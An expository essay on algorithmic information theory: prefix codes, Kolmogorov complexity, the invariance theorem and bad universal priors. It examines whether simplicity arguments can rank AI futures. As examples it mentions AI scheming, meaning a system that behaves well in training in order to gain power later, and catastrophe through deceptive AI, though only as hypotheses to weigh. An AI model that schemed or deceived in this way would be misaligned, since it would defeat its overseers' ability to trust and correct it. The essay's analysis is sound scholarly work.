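# Description-length arguments about which AI futures are likely

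## How program length is turned into probability

A description-length argument assigns lower probability to things that take longer to describe, with length measured in bits in a stated language. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted to use it to predict how a sequence of data would continue. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to a harder problem, comparing the probabilities of whole futures that no past case closely resembles.

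The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building artificial general intelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On this view, everyone now alive will die without the technology, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied with a parable in which the technology is an incoming asteroid and the people who welcome it reason like a cult. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, from early 2026, turns these positions into two idealised forecasters who know the same history of AI and whose models fit it equally well. In the first forecaster's concepts, a catastrophe through deceptive AI has a short description, while a future in which institutions keep the technology under control needs a long one. In the second forecaster's concepts, the lengths are reversed. Each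 forecaster therefore considers the future the other expects to be more complicated, and so less likely.

The essay presents the pairing as hypothetical and does not claim to speak for either man. Real disputes can somewhat resemble it, though. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out, premise by premise, an exchange about extinction risk in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took the pessimistic side. Both parties regarded extinction as unacceptable and mostly agreed on current facts. They disagreed about questions such as whether step-by-step improvement can guarantee lasting safety and which analogy fits AI best. When values and present facts don't settle a question, a forecaster needs a starting probability, and simplicity is one possible basis for choosing it.

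### Programs and codes

Measuring how complicated something is requires a language for describing it and a way to measure the descriptions. A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a computer takes as input and carries out. The standard theoretical computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to write and where to move. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given an encoding of that machine's rules and its input. Programs in Python, Lisp and other general-purpose languages can do the same. There are infinitely many universal machines, and they differ in how programs for them must be written. The one chosen for measuring program length is called the reference machine.

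A program's length means little unless the machine can tell where the program ends. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so each one's end is unambiguous. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a small example with four symbols.

| Symbol | Codeword | Length L | 2^-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
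| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

A receiver who gets the stream 0111010110 can read it from left to right as ADABC, recognising each symbol at its last bit. If the codewords for A, B, C and D were instead 10, 110, 1 and 0, the string 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

The fractions in the last column add up to exactly 1, and they could not add up to more. Every infinite sequence of bits can be read as a binary number between 0 and 1, and the sequences that begin with a given codeword of length L fill an interval of width 2^-L. In a prefix-free code these intervals never overlap, so their widths sum to at most 1. Kraft's theorem combines this bound with its converse, that any list of lengths for which the widths sum to at most 1 belongs to some prefix-free code. One can construct such a code by laying the intervals side by side, widest first, and reading off the codewords.

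Non-negative numbers that sum to 1 form a probability distribution (if they sum to less, some probability is left over). If a fair coin toss decides each bit, the probability of producing a particular codeword of length L is 2^-L. Conversely, an outcome of probability p can have a codeword of length -log2 p. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Their codewords have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, and 6 bits for each of the last four. Reporting the winner then takes two bits on average, compared with three for a code that gives every horse a codeword of the same length, and no prefix-free code does better. When -log2 p is not a whole number, it is rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains in its background material that lengths and probabilities are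 interchangeable apart from this rounding.

Calling a future "simple" can therefore be the same claim as calling it "probable". Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is relative to a code exactly as high probability is relative to a distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2 and some rosier future 1/1,024. She can write down a code in which catastrophe takes one bit and the rosier future takes ten. If she then cites the nine extra bits as a reason to doubt the rosier future, she is only repeating her opinion. Length can count as a reason only if the code has some source other than her view of the outcome.

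### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The reference machine is supposed to be that source. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and halt. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is the machine and |p| is the length of program p. The programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

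The first ten billion digits of pi fill forty billion bits at four bits a digit, but a short program can compute them from a known series and stop at the right digit. Most strings allow no such saving, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that, for a fixed description method and random data, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A large saving is therefore a sign of a real pattern, provided the method was fixed before the data arrived.

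For the universal prior, feed the reference machine random bits, one coin toss each time it calls for another. A given program of length L turns up with probability 2^-L. The universal prior of x is the total chance of getting x this way:

P(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Solomonoff's first version of this sum was infinite because his programs did not have to mark their own end. If a program ignored anything added after it, the sum counted it again for every possible addition. With prefix-free programs, Kraft's theorem limits the total to at most 1. The shortest program for x contributes 2^-K(x), and the coding theorem shows that all the others together raise the sum by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every x, so people often write the prior as 2^-K(x). This approximation works well when lengths differ greatly, but the constant may matter when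 they differ only slightly.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the same prior without assuming that simpler programs are more likely. It treats all 2^ℓ input strings of some large length ℓ as equally likely. A program of length L fixes only L bits of the string, and the rest are padding that can take any value. So 2^(ℓ-L) of the strings run that program, a share of 2^-L. Shorter programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them, and each additional bit halves the share.

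The same weighting applies to hypotheses, which here are computable rules that assign probabilities to observations. The prior weight of a hypothesis is 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and every computable hypothesis keeps some weight. William of Ockham's razor favours the simplest theory, and shorter hypotheses get more weight.

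### A difference of ten bits

Suppose that hypothesis A takes 100 bits on the reference machine and hypothesis B takes 110. Their weights are 2^-100 and 2^-110. Only the ratio matters for comparing them, and it is 2^10, so the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. If these were the only two candidates, A would start with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The ten-bit difference is only slightly more than one character of ordinary source code, which usually takes up eight bits.

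Bayes' rule then updates the odds on the evidence. The new odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Observations that are 1,024 times more probable under B than under A therefore make the two equally likely. The same calculation can be done in bits, using log loss, which is -log2 of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. B's total loss must be ten bits lower than A's to make up for its ten extra bits of length. If B gives each new observation a probability of 0.8 and A gives it 0.4, B gains one bit per observation and draws level after ten. If both always give the same probability to what happens, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many observations are made.

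Every description-length argument, even an informal one, needs four steps, each of which can fail: choose a reference machine, encode the rival hypotheses as programs for it, compare the programs' lengths, and update on the evidence.

The choice of machine can decide the result. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string (the invariance theorem), but the theorem does not guarantee that this constant is below ten bits. Encoding is hard because people in a debate seldom state hypotheses that a machine could run. "AI development ends badly" is a scenario, a partial description that countless detailed histories would satisfy, and the length of the English phrase is a poor guide to the length of a program. A comparison may therefore rest on poor estimates of length. Updating may also change almost nothing. For the two idealised forecasters, the track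 record of AI is about equally probable on either view, so each one's conclusion stays close to the prior. A forecaster who says only that a rival's future "needs too many assumptions" is guessing at the comparison of lengths without having chosen a machine or encoded the hypotheses.

### Why the lengths are always estimates

Even with an agreed machine and a precise encoding, no general procedure can find K. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute K for any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a bound B. This second program consists of fixed instructions plus the number B, which takes about 2 log2 B bits to write in self-delimiting form. If the fixed instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the whole program is about 1,023 bits long. But it prints a string that was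 chosen because no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print it. The reasoning follows Berry's paradox, in which a nineteen-syllable phrase describes the smallest number that twenty syllables cannot describe.

Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), since K(x) is no greater than that program's length, though someone may later find a shorter one. Lower bounds are much harder to establish, because one would have to show that every shorter program fails to print x. Some of those programs never halt, and no general method can tell which. Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system of axioms also has a ceiling, set roughly by the system's own complexity, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. In Bédard's illustration, if the standard axioms of set theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings would be more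 complex than that, but the axioms could not prove it for any of them.

Showing that future A is simpler than future B requires an upper bound for A and a lower bound for B, but debaters have at most an upper bound for each. In the example, the shortest program anyone has found for B takes 110 bits, but a 90-bit program might still exist. To rule out every program of 100 bits or fewer, someone would have to determine the behaviour of more than 10^30 bit strings. The gap between two upper bounds also partly reflects how much effort went into finding each program. A forecaster who has spent years finding compact ways to state one view of AI, and an afternoon on the opposing view, will have a shorter program for the first even if the second is simpler.

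### The case for simplicity, and the objection

All of this assumes that shorter hypotheses deserve more belief. One defence is that scientists do prefer simple theories. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who built an algorithmic prior into their 2007 definition of machine intelligence, described that preference as what people generally consider rational. The padding argument is more fundamental, since it seems to derive the preference from indifference alone. But the indifference is over inputs to a particular machine, and a fair coin is not the only way to produce them. Sterkenburg points to a theorem that universal machines fed from quite different random sources yield the same family of priors. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35 and a program of two 0s has 0.01, so a program's length no longer determines its weight, even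 though the family of priors is the same.

There is also a counting argument that probability must eventually fall as programs get longer. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to any other threshold above zero, so in an infinite list of programs, all those beyond some length must fall below it. This is true of every prior, including one that gives 110-bit programs more probability than 100-bit ones and starts to decline only at a million bits.

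Defenders rely more on performance. A predictor that averages over many hypotheses, in proportion to their weights, never accumulates more than -log2 w bits of log loss beyond that of a hypothesis with weight w. Under the universal prior this excess, called the regret, is at most the hypothesis's complexity, so if the truth is simple the predictor learns it with little extra loss. The guarantee holds, but Sterkenburg doubts that it comes from simplicity, since the proof needs only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. If A and B swapped weights, the same kind of guarantee would hold, but the ten extra bits of possible loss would apply to the other hypothesis.

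The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the general principle that simpler hypotheses are more often true, saying they can find no serious foundation for it. They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, where it saves computation and helps predictions carry over to new data. They quote an earlier paper by Sterkenburg that defends Occam's razor as a means to such ends, without assuming that the truth is simple. They add that nature contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, and ask why scientists should pick a single hypothesis when they could report predictions under every plausible one.

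The universal prior can accommodate an intricate world, since short laws may produce a galaxy just as a short program produces the digits of pi. It also gives every computable hypothesis some probability. The main objection, that its odds lack justification, is harder to answer. A ten-bit advantage gives a hypothesis odds of 1,024 to 1 over its rival, but neither indifference over inputs nor a bound on regret shows that hypotheses with such an advantage turn out to be true that much more often. We could test those odds against a record of settled questions if someone had encoded the competing hypotheses on one machine before the answers were known. No such record exists for a future without precedent.

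## How much a change of machine can alter a comparison

The programs for hypotheses A and B will generally have different lengths on another reference machine, so A's ten-bit advantage may grow, shrink or reverse. The invariance theorem limits the size of this change, but for the languages people use, the limit is usually far more than ten bits.

### The interpreter argument

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter, a program that reads V's programs and carries them out as V would. Suppose the shortest interpreter takes c1 bits. Take the shortest V-program that prints a string x, put the interpreter in front of it and feed the whole thing to U. The machine reads the interpreter, simulates V on the rest and prints x. The combined program has K_V(x) + c1 bits, and the shortest U-program for x can't be longer than that:

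K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c1.

By the same construction, if V needs c2 bits to interpret U's programs, then K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c2. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c1 and c2 are the same for every string, which completes the proof.

Solomonoff gave the argument informally in 1964, and Kolmogorov and Chaitin reached the theorem independently in 1965 and 1966, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Solomonoff called the string placed in front of the program the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. Kolmogorov's definition is less strict. It doesn't require the machine to accept an interpreter followed by another machine's program, only that no other machine's descriptions be shorter by more than a constant. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) prove in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that the two definitions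 produce exactly the same collection of complexity functions, so the difference doesn't matter for lengths.

### What happens to a gap

When a forecaster switches from U to V, the lengths of A and B can each rise by up to c2 bits or fall by up to c1. A's advantage is K(B) minus K(A), so it falls most if A's program grows by c2 bits while B's shrinks by c1, and it rises most in the opposite case. The advantage can therefore move by up to c1 + c2 bits in either direction, which is the total overhead of translating both ways. The argument covers computable hypotheses as well as strings, since a program can specify either.

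Suppose A is 40 bits shorter than B on U, and each interpreter takes 200 bits. Changing machines can then shift the comparison by up to 400 bits in either direction. A's advantage on V lies somewhere between -360 and +440 bits, so the theorem doesn't determine even which hypothesis is simpler on V. The prior odds favour A by about a trillion to one on U, but on V they could be anywhere from about 10^108 to 1 against A to about 10^132 to 1 in its favour.

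The actual change may be much smaller than these limits, because a change of machine affects a comparison only if it alters the lengths of the two hypotheses by different amounts. If V adds 150 bits to every program, for example, both hypotheses become 150 bits longer and the advantage stays at 40 bits.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a two-line Python program that prints zeros for ever with a six-line program that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. Neth offers these as toy programs and does not claim that they are the shortest. Relative to what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second string is simpler. An example would be a version of Python whose print command outputs the bit in its brackets the first ten times and the opposite bit after that. The two-line program would then print ten zeros followed by endless ones, and the six-line program would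 print only zeros. An interpreter between the two versions needs little more than a counter, so it can be short, but the original advantage was only four lines.

Neth concludes that simplicity depends on which operations a language treats as basic. This is a variant of a point the philosopher Nelson Goodman made in 1955 about predicates such as "green". Someone who prefers ordinary Python has to defend that preference on grounds other than simplicity.

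### Two readings of "up to a constant"

The theorem does not remove this problem, though textbook statements of it can suggest that it does. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the complexity of an object as an intrinsic attribute, independent of the method of description. Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses of this claim, depending on whether the machines or the string is fixed first, and the theorem supports only one of them.

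Once two machines U and V are fixed, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c. With 200-bit interpreters, the difference is at most 0.2 bits per symbol for a string of 1,000 bits and 0.0002 for a string of a million. As x grows, the difference per symbol approaches zero, so the choice of machine hardly matters to someone studying the long-run compressibility of a data source.

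If someone chooses the machines after seeing the string, the difference "can be literally anything", in Sterkenburg's words. For example, one machine may have the string built in, while another requires a long preamble before every program. The theorem still holds for any two machines, but c now depends on a choice made after the string was known, and c can be arbitrarily large.

A 200-bit difference in description length means that the weights two machines give the same string differ by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed universal priors, only the t-th roots of the probabilities they give a sequence of length t must converge. If the ratio between the probabilities stays at 2^200, the ratio between their roots is about 1.15 for a sequence of length 1,000 and about 1.0001 for one of length 1,000,000, so the roots nearly agree even though the probabilities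 still differ by a factor of about 10^60.

In disputes about a particular future, the hypotheses are given before the description language is chosen. Forecasters may use different languages to describe the same two hypotheses, such as catastrophe through deceptive AI and continued control by institutions. Later observations may change the odds, but they don't make the hypotheses longer, so the constant doesn't shrink relative to their length and its actual size matters.

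### How long interpreters are

*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reproduces an estimate that Kolmogorov made in 1965. He doubted that anyone could single out one machine without being arbitrary, but expected "reasonable" choices to give complexities that differed by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of a text such as *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes. The novel has roughly three million characters, and printed English carries about one bit of information per character, because a reader who knows the language can guess most letters from the ones before. The novel's complexity would then be about three million bits, and a difference of 300 bits would change it by about one part in ten thousand.

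That is excellent precision for measuring the size of a novel, but comparing probabilities puts the discrepancy in an exponent. In a passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, accepted that a constant of a few hundred bits was probably achievable but argued that, where complexity appears in an exponent, only some tens of bits would be acceptable in practice. He designed a machine with this in mind and thought one version might meet the target. Bauwens and colleagues report that apparently nobody has used the machine since.

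Very short interpreters that programmers have written give more concrete figures. John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004 to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. Every program in this language is a mathematical function written in bits. *Binary Lambda Calculus* lists the sizes of several interpreters. Justine (2022), a programmer's web page, describes a 383-byte interpreter for the language, small enough to attach to a compressed file so that the file can unpack itself. Bauwens and colleagues add a rougher comparison, that a Pascal interpreter or compiler in the era of 8-bit computers could sometimes fit into several kilobytes.

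| Language interpreted | Where the interpreter runs | Size in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight commands | A byte-based version of binary lambda calculus | 829 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | An ordinary computer | 3,064 | Justine |
| Pascal | An 8-bit computer | Roughly 10,000 to 100,000 | Bauwens and colleagues |

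The smallest figure doesn't measure a change of machine, because translating a language into itself requires no extra bits. The Brainfuck interpreter does translate between two languages, but only in one direction, and Tromp leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". All of these sizes are upper bounds. Even if the reverse interpreter took zero bits, an 829-bit interpreter would allow prior odds to change by a factor of about 10^249.

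Rathmanner and Hutter assume that any two "natural" systems have short interpreters for each other. They acknowledge that a formal version of this assumption would need to specify how short, but they give no number. Based on the available figures, Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits seem attainable for languages designed to be tiny and optimistic for others, while Levin's tens of bits are still only hoped for.

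### Translating a forecaster's concepts

Two forecasters differ much less than Pascal and lambda calculus do, because they share a natural language, arithmetic and most of science. It is fairer to model them as having reference machines with a large common core, plus a few built-in concepts that only one of them has. Translating from one machine to the other then requires defining the missing concepts in terms of the core. The length of a written explanation of those concepts, at one bit per character, gives a rough estimate of how many bits the translation needs.

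The explanation of scheming as "an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own" has 87 characters, so it takes about 90 bits at one bit per character. At the same rate, a page of 3,000 characters takes 3,000 bits, and a 200-page book takes 600,000.

Suppose two forecasters each use a machine with the concepts for their favoured future built in, so that this future takes 100 bits to describe, and explaining the other forecaster's concepts takes another 200 bits. On the first forecaster's machine, catastrophe takes 100 bits and continued control takes 300. On the second's, the lengths are reversed. Switching machines turns a 200-bit advantage for catastrophe into a 200-bit disadvantage, a change of 400 bits, which is the most the theorem allows. Each forecaster ends up with odds of about 10^60 to 1 for the favoured future, although they disagree only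 about which of two short explanations is built into the machine. Hardly anyone in the AI debate claims such confidence, so either forecasters do not really weight futures by program length, or they treat each other's concepts as adding almost nothing to it.

The second possibility has a formal counterpart. Bauwens and colleagues show how to add any chosen function to a machine by making every old program one bit longer. If a program starts with 1, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. If it starts with 0, the new machine applies the added function to the output of the rest. A program that uses the function no longer needs to include its definition. If the first forecaster's machine gained the other's concepts in this way, both futures would take 101 bits and simplicity would favour neither. Translating a program from the old machine to the new one adds only one bit, while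 translating in the other direction can require the function's full definition. The theorem does not require a forecaster to add the function, however.

Character counts can overestimate or underestimate the length of a program. They can be too high because written explanations contain examples and repetition that a program could leave out. They can be too low because explanations rely on what readers already know. The explanation of scheming uses "goals", "training" and "power" as if everyone agreed on what they mean, but a program would have to define whatever the common core lacked, so the true length could be many times larger. But a concept that both futures require lengthens both programs and largely cancels out of the comparison. The estimate is good enough for orders of magnitude. Forty bits, the advantage in the earlier example, corresponds to a phrase about as long as "institutions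 keep the technology in check". It would be surprising if people from two schools of thought could explain their views to each other in less.

### When a comparison survives

Some comparisons give the same answer whichever machine is used. Suppose that forecasters agree on a set of acceptable machines and measure A's advantage on one of them. Switching to another machine can reduce that advantage by at most the combined length of the two programs that translate between the machines, one in each direction. If the advantage exceeds the largest combined length between the original machine and any other in the set, A is simpler on all of them. To guarantee odds of at least 1,024 to 1 on every machine, the advantage must exceed that length by at least ten bits. A smaller advantage might also survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and forecasters would have to compare the programs on each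 machine separately. The set of all universal machines has no largest combined length, so no advantage is big enough to guarantee that A is simpler on all of them.

A long patterned string and a long random one meet the condition easily. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones. The ordinary compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same output, so even description methods designed for quite different purposes differ by only about 300 bits. There is less than a one-in-a-million chance that any program can shorten a record of 65,536 fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits, because short programs are so scarce. The string of ones is therefore almost certainly simpler than the record of tosses by at least 65,461 bits.

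That advantage remains as long as translation adds no more than about eight kilobytes. This is enough for two interpreters of 10,000 bits each, the low end of the range that Bauwens and colleagues suggest, but not for two of 100,000 bits each. Longer strings would solve the problem, since a million random bits take about a million bits to describe, while a string of a million ones takes hardly more bits to describe than a string of 65,536 ones. The forecasters must choose their machines before anyone tosses the coin, or somebody could propose a machine with the result built in.

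Rathmanner and Hutter introduce complexity with a similar pair, a thousand 9s in a row and a random thousand-digit number. Their program for the 9s has 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits each, and a typical random number of that length needs about 3,300 bits. A pair of interpreters the size of Tromp's for Brainfuck would be too small to cancel this advantage of roughly 3,000 bits, but a pair the size of a Pascal interpreter would be large enough, even though the 9s seem obviously simpler.

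For rival futures the condition is much harder to meet. If each school of thought needs a page to explain its concepts to the other, the translation cost is about 6,000 bits. If a forecaster objects that the other side's future requires five extra assumptions, each 80 characters long, the difference is only about 400 bits. It would reach 6,000 bits only if the rival future needed two more pages of description that nobody could shorten. Counting shows that almost every sequence of coin tosses is incompressible, but it gives no such assurance about a scenario that somebody has put into words, because the scenario is not a random draw from a known set of strings.

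## Results showing that a universal prior can favour almost any outcome

The length of the program that translates between two machines limits how much changing machines can shift a comparison. This limit alone does not show that any machine reaches it, but several constructions show that some do. The simplest is an ordinary universal machine with one item built in.

### A machine with a shortcut

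Let U be an ordinary universal machine and c any string we want to favour. For any chosen number k, we can define a second machine, V, which starts by reading k bits of input. If all k bits are zeros, V treats the rest of the input exactly as U would. Otherwise, V prints c and halts. V is universal because it can run any program for U with k zeros added to the front.

There are 2^k possible openings, and all but one of them lead to c. Random coin tosses therefore produce c with probability

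P_V(c) ≥ (2^k - 1) × 2^-k = 1 - 2^-k.

For k = 10 this is 1,023/1,024, or 99.9 per cent. The program for any other string x is its old program plus ten zeros, so K_V(x) = K_U(x) + 10 and P_V(x) = P_U(x)/1,024. The odds among the other strings do not change.

The probability of c comes from the number of programs that print it. The shortest of them has ten bits, so the usual approximation 2^-K would give c a weight of only 1/1,024. The coding theorem permits this discrepancy because its constant depends on the machine. A small change to V removes most of it. If V prints c after reading a 1, without reading the remaining bits, every string keeps the same probability but the complexity of c drops from ten bits to one.

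Nothing in the definition restricts c, which could be a detailed history of the coming century. An interpreter that runs V's programs on U has to contain c, so if c takes 100,000 bits on U, the interpreter is about that long too. The invariance theorem still holds. The description of c is now part of the machine instead of the program, so it no longer counts towards program length.

Guarantees about prediction do not rule out V either. V gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that U gives it, so a forecaster using V loses at most ten bits more than one using U. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain of c in advance and still satisfy the kind of regret bound that defenders of the universal prior rely on.

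The same construction applies to the goals of AI systems. Suppose training amounts to drawing a value function, a rule that ranks outcomes, from a universal prior and keeping it only if it passes certain tests. Some functions that pass might still be catastrophic if a powerful system pursued them. The chance of catastrophe is the total prior weight of the catastrophic functions that pass, divided by the total prior weight of all functions that pass.

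If c is one of those catastrophic functions, V gives it a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, so the chance of catastrophe is at least that high. If c is instead a harmless function that passes, the chance is at most 1/1,024. These bounds hold whether the tests let through one catastrophic function or a billion. A simplicity prior therefore puts no limit on the risk until someone specifies the machine and shows that it resembles the real training process.

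### Mixing in any hypothesis

V's prior is a weighted average, with a weight of 1,023/1,024 on certainty that c will appear and 1/1,024 on U's prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this. Let ξ be a universal prior and ρ any computable hypothesis, which may itself assign probabilities. Then

ξ' = qξ + q'ρ

is also a universal prior, provided that q is a positive fraction, q' is a fraction that is not negative, and the two add up to at most 1. The proof takes one line. Every hypothesis keeps q times its old weight, which is still positive, and ρ receives an extra q'. Universality requires positive weight on every hypothesis, and mixing preserves that.

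Leike and Hutter use the lemma to study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI holds a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less. Nobody could build AIXI, because it is uncomputable, but some researchers treat it as an ideal for machine intelligence.

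Take any computable policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. It could be "do nothing". Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the agent's first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call zero reward for ever "hell". They form the mixture

ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

for some small number ε, and call it the dogmatic prior.

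With ε = 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 100 to 1, so the agent is 99 per cent confident that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobeying earned the maximum reward under ξ, it would be worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. An agent that expects more than 0.01 from obeying will therefore obey. Its confidence never falls while it obeys, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything an obedient agent can observe. Only disobeying could produce evidence that separates the two hypotheses, and the agent will not disobey. This is an example of evidential screening, where the available evidence is about equally probable under rival hypotheses.

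The resulting behaviour can be very poor. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also scores one third, while random guessing would score one half. Given several slot machines, AIXI may keep playing any one that pays something forever. The argument fails when the agent maximises only its next reward. AIXI then learns to predict sequences, because threats about the distant future don't affect its choices.

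Forced exploration can remove the dependence on the choice of machine in the long run. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible under any universal prior. It does this by taking exploratory actions that it predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous, which would be a poor strategy where a mistake might be irreversible.

A universal prior can also make an agent indifferent. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and chooses 0 or 1 at each. Leike and Hutter build a machine that reads m random bits before the rest of its program and flips the agent's action wherever the random bit is 1. If the agent chooses 101 and the random bits are 011, the environment receives 110. The environment is equally likely to receive any of the eight three-bit strings, whatever the agent chooses, so the agent's choices have no effect on its expected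 reward. Every policy is optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

These priors also affect the definition of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the test use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show what can happen when the two machines differ.

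Suppose AIXI's first action under its own prior is to turn left. In one possible environment, turning left first leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. A test can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and give the remaining 0.001 to an ordinary universal prior. The test still covers every computable environment, but AIXI scores at most 0.001 on it, while any agent that does not start by turning left scores at least 0.999.

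Even with the test fixed, giving AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior can also bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent could achieve. Conversely, every computable policy scores almost the maximum on some test, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

AIXI has one good property under every universal prior: no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly its choices.

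Changing the machine does less damage to pure prediction than to an agent's choices. It changes the bound on a universal predictor's errors on a computable sequence by only a constant, because the data keep arriving whatever the predictor predicts. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct that prior. A society deciding whether to build a technology may be closer to the agent's position, since some of the relevant evidence would appear only after it had acted.

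### Setting every probability at once

The mixing lemma also lets a forecaster choose probabilities for a whole set of outcomes. Suppose the forecaster writes down ten yes-or-no questions about AI over the coming decades. Ten bits can record the answers, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. The forecaster can assign these patterns any probabilities that add up to 1.

Let ρ be the hypothesis that draws a pattern according to this table and then continues with zeros. The mixture 0.999ρ + 0.001ξ is a universal prior. It gives each pattern at least 99.9 per cent of its probability in the table, and the total for any group of patterns is within 0.001 of the table's total. The same method works for strings of any finite length and with any margin above zero. Someone with the opposite opinions can fill in a different table and get another universal prior.

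An exact match is impossible because a universal machine fed random bits always has some chance of producing nothing more after any given output, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. The probabilities of the 1,024 patterns therefore add up to slightly less than 1. The prior must also give every pattern a probability above zero. For a finite list of questions, universality imposes no other restriction of practical importance.

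Sterkenburg points out that for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine whose early approximations imitate that method alone. Every forecasting method in use therefore counts as an approximation to some universal prior. Some writers treat the universal prior as an ideal that practical methods should approximate, but this criterion does not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

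### Priors written without short programs

The constructions so far start from a machine and alter it, but Wood and colleagues show that one can instead start by choosing weights for the hypotheses. They compare two ways to define a universal prior. The first feeds random bits to a universal machine. The second averages all the hypotheses that programs can approximate, using any positive weights that a program can approximate from below. Earlier authors knew that the two definitions agreed up to constant factors, and Wood and colleagues prove that they produce exactly the same class of priors.

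We can get weights from a machine because each program begins with a codeword that picks out a hypothesis, and a codeword of length L gives its hypothesis a weight of 2^-L. We can also build a machine from weights by splitting each weight into powers of one half and giving each part a codeword of the corresponding length. Three hypotheses are enough to illustrate this step, although the real list is infinite.

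| Hypothesis | Chosen weight | Split into | Codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 0 and 100 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 101 |

Hypothesis A gets the shortest codeword because somebody gave it the largest weight. At no point does the construction ask whether A is simple.

The original proof had a gap because its list of machines covered every hypothesis but perhaps not every machine. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) fixes this by inserting a known universal machine at a suitable place in the list.

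The same paper gives the full version of the earlier result about biased coins. The random input can come from any computable source, provided no single infinite sequence has positive probability and every codeword has some chance of appearing. Sterkenburg concludes that the links to indifference and to Occam's razor may come from writing the definition with a fair coin and that, if so, they lose support.

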